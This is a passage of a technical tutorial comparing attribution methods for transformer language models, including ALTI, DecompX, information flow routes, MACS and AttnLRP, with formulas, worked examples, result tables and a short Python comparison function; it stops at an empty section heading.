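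A long vector can point against the output it is part of, which its length doesn't reveal. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score each term by its closeness to the block's output. Their method is called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). Let $T_i(x_j)$ be everything that token *j* adds to the output $y_i$, summed over heads and including the residual connection when *j* = *i*. The contribution is

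$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds the absolute values of a vector's entries. The ordinary Euclidean length uses their squares, so the few very large entries in these models dominate it.

Suppose three tokens write (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), so the output is (4, 1) and its L1 norm is 5. The L1 distances from the three vectors to the output are 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting each distance from 5 and setting negative results to 0 gives 3, 1 and 0, or shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Shares based only on the vectors' Euclidean lengths would be 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, which credits the third token even though its vector has a negative dot product with the output.

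The clipping can also make ALTI miss a large contribution that another token partly cancels. If the tokens write (4, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), the output is (2, 1), with an L1 norm of 3. The first vector is also 3 away from the output, so it scores zero, and ALTI attributes the whole output to the third token, even though removing the first token would change the output most.

### Gains over plain rollout in encoders

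ALTI's contributions are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so the matrices can replace $\hat{A}_\ell$ in the rollout product. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, also multiply layer matrices, but they keep lengths and extend the calculation to the end of the layer. If $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}$ is token *j*'s part of the attention block's normalised output, GlobEnc scores it by the length of

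$$\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j}\approx g_{\tilde z_i^+}(\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}),$$

where $\tilde z_i^+$ is the sum that enters the second normalisation. Although the paper's title refers to the whole encoder layer, GlobEnc leaves out the MLP's direct contribution. The MLP affects the scores only through the divisor in that normalisation.

The researchers applied rollout to several versions of the layer matrix on BERT-base classifiers and compared the token scores with gradients multiplied by input embeddings. The table shows the average rank correlations for film-review sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate-speech detection (HateXplain).

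| Layer matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal halves | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, equal halves | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

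On SST-2 and MNLI, correcting the mixing weight alone helps less than switching to lengths, and doing both works far better than either. The fifth row shows that modelling one more component can make a summary much worse. Ferrando and colleagues found that the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, so the sensitivity may come from using ordinary lengths, which large entries dominate.

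Agreement with gradients is only one test. Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. These are their results for BERT, where a larger drop is better:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
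| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

In a separate comparison on SST-2 that changed only the scoring method, ordinary distance gave 0.300 and length gave 0.134. Much of ALTI's advantage therefore comes from taking direction into account. Both sets of results date from 2022 and come from encoders without a causal mask, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a current decoder.

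### Carrying vectors through the MLP

Like plain rollout, a product of contribution matrices still credits content that an upper head's OV matrix would discard. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by splitting the vector at every position into one part per input token, $x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and passing each part through the layers. Leaving out biases, the attention step is

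$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_V^hW_O^h.$$

A part that the OV matrix maps to zero now disappears, as it does in the model.

The MLP's activation function is nonlinear, so it can't be split exactly among tokens. DecompX replaces it at each neuron with a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the neuron's actual output divided by its input. It multiplies each token's part of the input by that slope, so the resulting parts still add up to the true output.

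The common ReLU activation turns negative inputs into zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, the input is 2, the slope is 1 and the contributions stay at 3 and −1. If they contribute 1 and −3, the input is −2, the slope is 0 and both contributions become zero. But removing the second token would switch the neuron on, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the token had no effect.

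DecompX also divides the bias terms among the tokens and passes the parts through the final classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each label, which rollout can't provide. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests on encoders.

The vectors take much more memory than a rollout matrix. For LLaMA-2 7B on 2,048 tokens, storing one layer's vectors as 16-bit numbers would take about 17 GB, even counting only the token pairs that the causal mask allows.

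*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors to zero within a layer, recomputes the layer and measures how much each position's output changes direction. This includes the MLP without approximating it, but the result is still one number per pair of positions, and combining these numbers across layers has the same problems as rollout.

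### Tests on current decoders

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep direction without ALTI's clipping. They project each term onto the output $o_i$ of the attention layer:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}
=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,f(x_j)).$$

The scores add up to 1 over all heads and tokens, but a token that opposes the output gets a negative score. In the example where ALTI's clipping failed, the three scores are 1.6, −0.8 and 0.2, so the first token ranks highest.

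They tested the size of this score on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, using maths problems and web text. In every layer, they set the vectors from the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The projection score did best at every removal rate, raw attention did worst, and taking direction into account gave the largest improvement. This is good evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to what a layer writes in current decoders. The test doesn't measure a gain over rollout, because it ranks tokens within layers and doesn't trace the scores back to the input.

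In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variance in contributions from tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. Attention multiplied by direction explained 83% for tokens after the first.

A sink can still be necessary even if its contribution is small. Its vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. They conclude that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up when a head spreads a little attention over many tokens. For instance, if ordinary tokens write +1 in some direction and the sink writes −0.2, the output in that direction is zero when the sink's attention weight is about 0.83, and −0.2 when the weight is 1.

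Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied contributions across the layers of decoders. In their tests on RoPE models, they used adjusted attention weights that were similar to ALTI's scores. The match with gradients described earlier therefore supports combining such scores with measured mixing weights, but only for average effects of position.

### Information flow routes

A full token matrix is hard to read even when its scores are accurate. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract a small graph for each prediction instead. Its nodes are the vectors at each position after each attention block and after each MLP block. Its edges are attention heads, MLP blocks and residual connections. If a node is the sum $y=z_1+\cdots+z_m$, the importance of each incoming edge is

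$$e_j=\frac{\max(0,\|y\|_1-\|y-z_j\|_1)}{\sum_k\max(0,\|y\|_1-\|y-z_k\|_1)}.$$

This is ALTI's rule, with a separate edge for each head and token.

The search starts at the top of the residual stream, at the position making the prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, moves down to the nodes they come from and repeats. Suppose the residual connection has importance 0.70, one head's edge from "Mary" has 0.20, and 100 other edges have 0.001 each. With τ = 0.04, the search keeps the first two edges and continues from the current position and from "Mary".

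This method computes each importance only from vectors the model has already computed. One search covers all input tokens, whereas maximum flow needs a separate optimisation for each token. Because the importances at a node sum to 1, at most 24 of its edges can exceed 0.04, however long the text is. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts on GPT-2 Small. They compare this with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching.

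The threshold can omit edges that are small individually but large in total. If 50 edges of 0.01 each made up half of an update, the graph would show none of them. The search also evaluates each edge only relative to its own node, so it keeps two successive edges of 0.05 although their product is 0.0025.

For prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes in GPT-2 Small included most of the heads that earlier patching experiments had identified. They also included heads that were active on nearly every prompt, which the researchers removed by subtracting the results for similar prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside patching, also notes that the method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components, but doesn't require matched pairs of prompts.

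The routes also showed that the first full stop in a text is an attention sink in Llama 2 7B, which checking only the first token would miss. This full stop passed through most layers almost unchanged, and it acted much like the beginning marker for later tokens. The LM Transparency Tool, an interactive viewer, implements the method.

### Which scores can replace attention in rollout

| Layer score | Use in the rollout product |
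|---|---|
| Lengths from attention only | Rescale each row to sum to 1, then add the residual connection |
| Lengths with the residual connection, including GlobEnc | Rescale each row, without adding the identity matrix |
| ALTI | Use directly |
| Projection scores | Signed, so the product no longer gives shares |
| Information flow routes | Sum the attention and residual edges for each pair of positions |
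| DecompX | No product needed |

Adding the identity matrix to a score that already includes the residual connection would count that connection twice. Signed scores can also become very large when terms nearly cancel. If two tokens write 1 and −0.9, the output is 0.1 and their projection scores are 10 and −9. Multiplying matrices of these scores over many layers can produce enormous positive and negative numbers.

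Heads can also cancel each other. Suppose the residual vector is (6, 0) and two heads write (5, 0) and (−5, 0) from the same token. Information flow routes give the first head an importance of 0.45 and the second zero, so the token gets credit even though its net contribution is zero. ALTI adds the heads' outputs first and gives the token zero, which correctly reflects its net contribution but hides the fact that both heads are active.

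All the methods in the table also treat the attention weights as fixed, even though they depend on the input. In "Marie Curie and Marie", the repetition head attends to "Curie" because an earlier layer has marked that position as following "Marie". The head copies "Curie", so "Curie" gets nearly all the credit. Changing the first "Marie" to "Anna" could shift the head's attention and change the prediction, but a contribution score counts only what passes through the value vectors. AttnLRP, which propagates relevance backwards from the output, also assigns credit through the softmax that computes the attention weights.

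## Comparing token summaries with gradients and interventions

An attention summary can look plausible without matching what the prediction depends on. Users can check one by scoring the same tokens with gradients and with interventions, then comparing the rankings. Standard rollout has done poorly on checks like this in large decoders, while one simpler attention score has done about as well as a strong backpropagation method. But gradients and interventions also rank tokens differently from each other, so neither provides a correct ranking to test against.

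### Setting up the comparison

Both kinds of attribution need a single number to explain. For "The capital of France is", a user could take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Lyon", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let $f$ be this difference and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The simplest useful gradient attribution is input times gradient:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

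It estimates how far $f$ would fall if $x_i$ became zero. Blank-out makes that change and measures the actual fall, which takes one extra run of the model per token.

Probabilities are a worse choice for $f$ because a gradient can miss a large effect where the probabilities flatten out, as in the earlier logistic example. If $f$ is instead the input to the logistic function, which the token raises from 0 to 7, both methods give 7.

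This function computes both scores for a Hugging Face model:

```python
def compare(model, ids, target, other):
    def margin(E):
        z = model(inputs_embeds=E).logits[0, -1].float()
        return z[target] - z[other]
    E = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_()
    full = margin(E)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(full, E)
    ixg = (grad * E).sum(-1)[0].detach()
    drop = []
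    with torch.no_grad():
        for i in range(ids.shape[1]):
            X = E.clone()
            X[0, i] = 0
            drop.append((full - margin(X)).item())
    return ixg, torch.tensor(drop)
```

Here `ids` holds one tokenised prompt, and `target` and `other` are the token numbers of the two answers. The attention summary to compare is the row for the last position, for example from `mixed_rollout_row`. All three rankings should cover the same tokens, excluding the beginning marker and template tokens. Gradient and blank-out scores can be negative, but most attention summaries can't, so the rankings should use absolute values.

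### Comparing ranks

Suppose the three methods give these invented scores:

| Word | Rollout | Input × gradient | Blank-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| capital | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| of | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| France | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| is | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With no ties, the rank correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. The correlation with blank-out is −0.6 for rollout and 0.9 for input times gradient.

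Ranking the words from last to first gives a correlation of 0.8 on this prompt, so a summary that reached 0.7 would look good but do worse than a rule based on position alone. A random ranking shows how much agreement to expect by chance, and a position-only ranking shows how much comes from word order. For prompts that follow a template, the average blank-out score at each position across other prompts is a stronger position-only baseline.

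Five words are too few to draw a conclusion from, so the user should repeat the comparison on a few hundred prompts and report the spread as well as the average. On long prompts, most tokens hardly matter and their ranking is mostly noise, so the overlap between two methods' top ten tokens is often more informative than a correlation over the whole prompt.

### Running a deletion test

A deletion test removes tokens in the order that a method ranks them and tracks how the output changes. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top tokens first should damage the output far more than removing the bottom tokens first. Lan and colleagues summarise the two resulting curves with the symmetric relevance gain, the area under the bottom-first curve minus the area under the top-first curve.

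Suppose removing the top 10% and 20% of tokens lowers the output's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.6, while removing the bottom 10% and 20% leaves it at 1 and then lowers it to 0.9. The average heights of the curves are 0.8 and 0.975, so the gain is 0.175. Plotting both curves next to those for random and position-only orders is useful because a method can get a positive gain just by identifying unimportant tokens.

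The removal method also matters. Deleting tokens shifts the positions of later ones, and zeroing their embeddings gives the model vectors that did not occur in its training. Lan and colleagues instead change the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed tokens. This preserves positions, but it tests only what reaches the output through attention to those tokens.

### Gradient-weighted attention and AttnLRP

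Gradient-weighted attention makes an attention summary specific to one output. For each attention weight, it computes how fast the chosen score would change if that weight changed, then multiplies the weight by this gradient. Eggen and colleagues describe a version by Barkan and colleagues that averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} A^{\ell h} \odot \max(0, G^{\ell h}),$$

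where $G^{\ell h}$ holds the gradients for one head's weights. The product is a first-order estimate of what each weight adds to the output, and the maximum drops weights that count against it.

In "Marie Curie and Marie", head A gives "Curie" a weight of 0.60, and head B gives the first "Marie" a weight of 0.30. If the gradients for these weights are 2 and 0.1, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1.2 and 0.03. Head A, which matters for this prediction, therefore counts for more than head B, whereas a plain average counts both heads equally.

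Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, also traces paths through the layers. It replaces the attention weights with relevance scores $R^{\ell h}$ that it propagates back from the output, and combines them as

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max(0, G^{\ell h} \odot R^{\ell h}).$$

The method then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. Because it already uses gradients, its agreement with another gradient method is weaker evidence than agreement between plain attention and a gradient method.

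AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, distributes the output's score backwards, layer by layer, to the input as relevance. At a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If two inputs add 2 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. The attention weight's half then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys, so tokens also receive relevance for their effect on the attention weights.

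### AtMan

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) intervenes on attention by multiplying the scores for one token by 0.1 before softmax, in every head of every layer. It then measures how much the loss on the target text rises, and repeats this for each token. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect.

Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 suppresses the token only if the score is positive. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, changing the 2 to 0.2 cuts the first token's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.25. But if the first token's score were −2, changing it to −0.2 would raise its weight from 0.04 to 0.18. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score would always lower the weight. Deiseroth and colleagues tried an additive version on images, where it worked slightly better than multiplication for single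 tokens and slightly worse for groups of similar tokens.

Interventions on a single token can miss repeated information. If a passage says "France" twice and the model can answer from either mention, blanking out just one has no effect. AtMan therefore suppresses the chosen token along with other tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, in proportion to that similarity.

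### MACS

Lan and colleagues' MACS score looks for tokens that receive strong attention in many layers. At each layer it takes the largest weight that any head at the last position gives to a token, then adds a floor, so that one layer with no attention can't erase the token's score. Apart from a small adjustment for attention to the generated text, the score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = \prod_\ell \left(0.8\,\max_h A^{\ell h}_{n,i} + 0.2\right),$$

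where $n$ is the last position. Suppose that in three layers the largest weights on token A are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, while those on token B are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Both add up to 1.8, but A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.17. Without the floor, B would score zero.

The formula uses only attention from the last position, so it needs far less memory than rollout. It also ignores value vectors and any information that reaches the last position through another token. The score is a heuristic, and the argument for using it is its performance in tests.

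### The test on Llama 3.1 8B

Lan and colleagues compared these methods on the same 350 questions they used to compare ways of combining heads. The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the passages averaged 169 tokens. The answer-location score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. For the deletion test, they masked up to 20% of the passage and compared the new response with the original by ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences.

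| Method | Answer location | Similarity, top tokens masked | Similarity, bottom tokens masked | Deletion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | not given | not given | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |

The large gap between rollout and the two best methods appears in both tests, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of metric. MACS's small lead over AttnLRP in locating answers is much less certain, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap and AttnLRP does slightly better on the deletion test.

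Rollout's deletion gain is slightly higher than AtMan's, but the intervals overlap here too. Masking AtMan's top tokens did more damage than masking rollout's. Rollout scored higher only because masking its lowest-ranked tokens did less damage than masking AtMan's. AtMan may have done badly partly because its default settings came from a search on images.

Rollout's gain is clearly better than chance, but the test had no position-only baseline. A preference for early words in the passage could produce some of the gain, and standard rollout has that preference in a decoder. Lan and colleagues attribute standard rollout's poor results to weak signals adding up over many paths, but the drift toward the first token is another likely cause. They left special tokens out of the ranking, which removes the sink but not the preference for early words.

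The methods also differ in speed. In the news-summary test that measured memory use, the model generated 7.5 tokens per second without attribution, 5.7 with MACS, 3.5 with AttnLRP, 3.0 with rollout and 1.7 with AtMan. The averages for rollout and AtMan leave out unfinished runs.

### Choosing the generation step

Rollout, AttnLRP and MACS produce a new ranking each time the model generates a token, and Lan and colleagues kept each method's highest answer-location score from any step. A user could not pick that step without already knowing where the answer was.

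Taking the best step also raises scores by chance. If the answer is one token in a passage of 169, the score is 1 divided by that token's rank, so a random ranking scores 0.034 on average. The best of ten random rankings scores about 0.18 on average. Taking the best step therefore helps a method whose rankings change a lot between steps more than one whose rankings stay the same.

This makes two of the comparisons harder to interpret. AtMan produces one ranking for the whole response, so there is no best step to choose. Rollout's margin over chance (0.147 against 0.113) may also be understated if its ranking changes little from step to step while the random baseline is redrawn each time. AttnLRP and MACS lead rollout by too much for the rule to explain easily, especially since the deletion test averages each method's scores over all steps.

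In 97.7% of cases, MACS reached its best step before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues see this as a sign that the model looks up the answer before writing it. This suggests that it would be fairer to score every method at the position that predicts the answer's first token.

### An earlier test of rollout

Deiseroth and colleagues tested rollout on a generative decoder in 2023. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on SQuAD, rollout scored 23.1, input times gradient 51.7, Chefer and colleagues' method 72.7, and AtMan 73.7.

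They call this score mean average precision, but it measures the percentage of a method's total attribution that falls on the answer, so it isn't comparable with the area under the precision-recall curve. Answers average 3.4 tokens in passages of about 153, so a method that scored every token equally would get roughly 2%. Rollout did much better than that, partly because the researchers appended the target answer to the prompt and used only the attention from those last positions. Any head that matches repeated words could then attend directly to the answer in the passage.

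Deiseroth and colleagues found that rollout gave large scores to the last two image patches in a model that combines images and text. They suggest the causal mask as a possible cause, but the mask alone should push weight toward the first patch, so something else was probably involved. They saw this effect on images, so it is not evidence that rollout favours late words.

### Locating the answer and explaining it

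A method can locate the answer in a passage without explaining why the model gave it. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, the question is which country Normandy is in, and MACS highlights "France" in the passage. But a language model could probably answer this without the passage. If it would still answer "France" with that word masked, a faithful method should give the word little credit, and an answer-location test would count this as a mistake.

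Human explanations have the same limitation. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attributions with the words that people had marked as evidence in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Across three models, with 351 to 493 examples each, overlap with the marked words had almost no correlation with their measure of faithfulness (absolute correlation below 0.04). They estimate that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so a weak link is still possible.

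Answer location is still useful for the narrower purpose of highlighting the sentence that supports an answer. A method that reliably finds that sentence is enough for this, regardless of what the model would have said without the passage.

### Different interventions, different verdicts

Basu and Chakraborty's faithfulness test keeps the top 20% of tokens and checks how much of the prediction survives. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction on the full input, $s(\emptyset)$ its score on an empty input, and $s(r)$ its score when only the chosen tokens remain. The share retained is

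$$\frac{s(r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}.$$

They repeat this for 50 random sets of the same size and report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the method beats. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

The measured effect of keeping only some tokens depends on whether the others are deleted or replaced. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain 79% of the increase over the empty input. Replacing the other words with tokens from other texts gives 0.61, or 39% of the increase.

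They applied both interventions to seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. The attention score was a plain average over all layers and heads, not rollout. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. The choice of intervention moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. For Qwen 2.5 7B on long film reviews, however, the rates were 94.9% and 96.3%, so that result depends much less on the intervention.

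Gradients did not do better overall. With deletion, 18 of the 56 results for attention and gradients fell below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradients. In some short reviews, the gradient method ranked the word "a" first and missed adjectives such as "gorgeous".

Changing the prompt wording also moved the gradient win rate for GPT-2 on e-SNLI from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time on this three-way task, so these attributions may explain little more than guesses.

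### Gradients against interventions

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested gradients alongside Value Zeroing, the intervention on value vectors described earlier. They removed tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the top-ranked, and measured how often the predicted label changed. These are their averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where higher is better:

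| Ranking | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |

Value Zeroing performed better than input times gradient on both sentiment tasks but worse on yes/no questions. The same reversal occurred with Mistral 7B. A summary that agreed perfectly with gradients would therefore get good results on one task and mediocre results on another.

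Last-layer attention scored close to Value Zeroing on all three tasks, although the intervention took 45 seconds per film review and attention took 0.3 seconds. The similar scores don't show that the two methods rank the same tokens highly.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some tests favour methods that give high scores to many tokens. Two older metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each token's score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and rewards methods whose kept tokens preserve the output. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability and rewards methods whose removed tokens change the output. On IMDb reviews, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores got a higher Soft-NS result (0.132 versus 0.032) because they left more of the review in place.

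Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals the same target π for every method:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^\alpha=\pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. Raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.40. The order stays the same, but the test keeps more tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

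After the correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for every model tested, but on Soft-NC they still beat at least two real methods on every model. In a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, random scores averaged 0.377, input times gradient 0.372 and last-layer attention 0.416. Last-layer attention also had the highest average of any method on Soft-NS. This is some evidence that simple attention scores can remain useful in an 80-layer model, but it is not evidence about rollout, which multiplies attention across all those layers.

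Huang and Chan also separate two effects of changing a token. Normally, removing a token changes both what other positions attend to and the content that tokens carry. In a second version of the test, they reuse the attention patterns from the original prompt, so only the content can change. This version is suited to testing contribution weights, which also treat attention as fixed. The normal version is better for finding out what would happen if the token were absent.

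### Long responses and reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through text that the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect effects. They apply any attribution method at each generation step, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each token, where the rows for prompt tokens are zero. The total influence along all paths is

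$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the first generated token draws 0.9 from prompt token 1 and 0.1 from prompt token 2. The second generated token draws 0.1 from prompt token 1, 0.3 from prompt token 2 and 0.6 from the first generated token. Prompt token 2 ranks first for the second generated token if we count only direct influence. If we include the indirect influence through the first generated token, prompt token 1 ranks first, with a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 compared with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 for prompt token 2.

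Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that need several steps. They report average improvements of up to 40% over methods that count only direct influence. The calculation makes much the same assumption as rollout, that influence passes along in fixed shares, but applies it between generated tokens instead of layers. It drops negative scores, so it can't represent a token that makes the answer less likely, and it has no effect when the response is only one token long.

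### Learning which heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use interventions to decide how much each head should count. They treat each head's attention weights as a feature and learn a coefficient for it, so that the weighted sum predicts the effect of removing parts of the context. Learning the coefficients takes many interventions, but scoring a new prompt then needs only its attention weights. They report that this works about as well as methods that run many interventions on every prompt.

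This is the weighted mean from earlier, with coefficients fitted to data. It suggests that plain averages fail partly because they count every head equally, not only because attention weights lack useful information. However, the coefficients are the same for every prompt, while the earlier OPT results suggest that they should depend on the text. Because the method is fitted to intervention results, a fair test needs new prompts and, ideally, a different kind of intervention.

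### Evidence by condition

None of the tests on large decoders described here measures rank agreement between rollout and gradients on individual prompts. Gradients and corrected rollout matched closely in position profiles averaged over a corpus, and the 2020 correlations were measured on small encoders. The table shows what the newer tests add and what they leave unanswered.

| Condition | What the evidence shows | Untested |
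|---|---|---|
| Depth | Standard rollout does poorly in 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Last-layer attention does well on Soft-NS and Soft-NC in 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. | Rollout with measured mixing weights on individual prompts, at several depths |
| Prompt length | With deletion, average attention had a higher win rate on long film reviews than on single sentences in five of seven models. Inputs stopped at 512 tokens. | Agreement on prompts of thousands of tokens |
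| Attention sinks | Rollout did poorly even when the ranking left out special tokens. | Whether contribution weights or a different treatment of sinks would fix this |
| Output-specific question | Rollout and MACS give the same scores for "Paris" and "Lyon" as the next token. Gradients, AttnLRP and AtMan can give different ones. | How well each method explains a choice between two competing answers |
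| Instruction tuning | Attention beat random sets in some base models and some tuned ones, with no consistent difference between the groups. | The same model before and after tuning |

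## Scoring the importance of single heads

Researchers score each head's importance, usually averaging the score over many prompts. A head can rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on another, partly because the scores measure different things. The table lists the main scores and the number of runs needed to compute each one for all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2 7B on one prompt.

| Score | Question | Runs |
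|---|---|---|
| Attention confidence | Does the head usually concentrate on one token? | 1 forward |
| Retrieval score | Does the head attend to the text that the model is copying? | 1 generated answer |
| Gradient score | How fast does the loss change as the head's output shrinks or grows? | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Zero ablation | What happens if the head writes nothing? | 1,025 forward |
| Mean ablation | How much does the output depend on what the head writes for this text in particular? | 1,025 forward, plus runs to compute the average |
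| Resample ablation | What happens if the head writes what it would for an unrelated text? | 1,026 forward |
| Activation patching | How much of the difference between two matched prompts passes through this head? | 1,026 forward |
| Attribution patching | The same, estimated from a gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### Scores from attention weights

Attention confidence is a head's largest attention weight at each position, averaged over all $T$ positions in a set of texts:

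$$c_h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max_j A^{h}_{ij}.$$

Voita and colleagues introduced head confidence, the average of a head's maximum attention weight at each position, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models. They left the end-of-sentence token out of the maximum. In a decoder, the attention sink must also be left out, or idle heads would get high scores. Even then, a head that is active at only a few positions gets a low score, because the score is averaged over all positions.

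Task-specific scores look only at the positions where a head should be active. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) hides a short passage in a long text and asks a question that the passage answers. A head gets credit for a token in the passage if its largest weight is on that token when the model generates the same token in its answer. If $K$ is the set of tokens in the passage and $C_h$ is the set for which the head gets credit, the retrieval score is

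$$r_h=\frac{|C_h|}{|K|}.$$

A head credited with 7 of 10 tokens scores 0.7, even if it is inactive on most other text. The score depends only on where the head attends, and it requires the model to copy the passage word for word.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* instead scores what a head writes by its effect on the answer token's logit, which is the token's score before softmax. If we ignore everything that later layers do with the head's output, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is

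$$-(1-p(y))\,u_y+\sum_{v\neq y}p(v)\,u_v,$$

where $y$ is the answer token, $p$ is the model's probability for a token, and $u_v$ is the vector that the final layer uses to compute the logit of token $v$. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, and the head's output adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.5 to that of "Lyon". To first order, the head lowers the loss by 0.4 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. Attention weights alone can't distinguish this head from one that attends to the same token but favours "Lyon".

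### The gradient score

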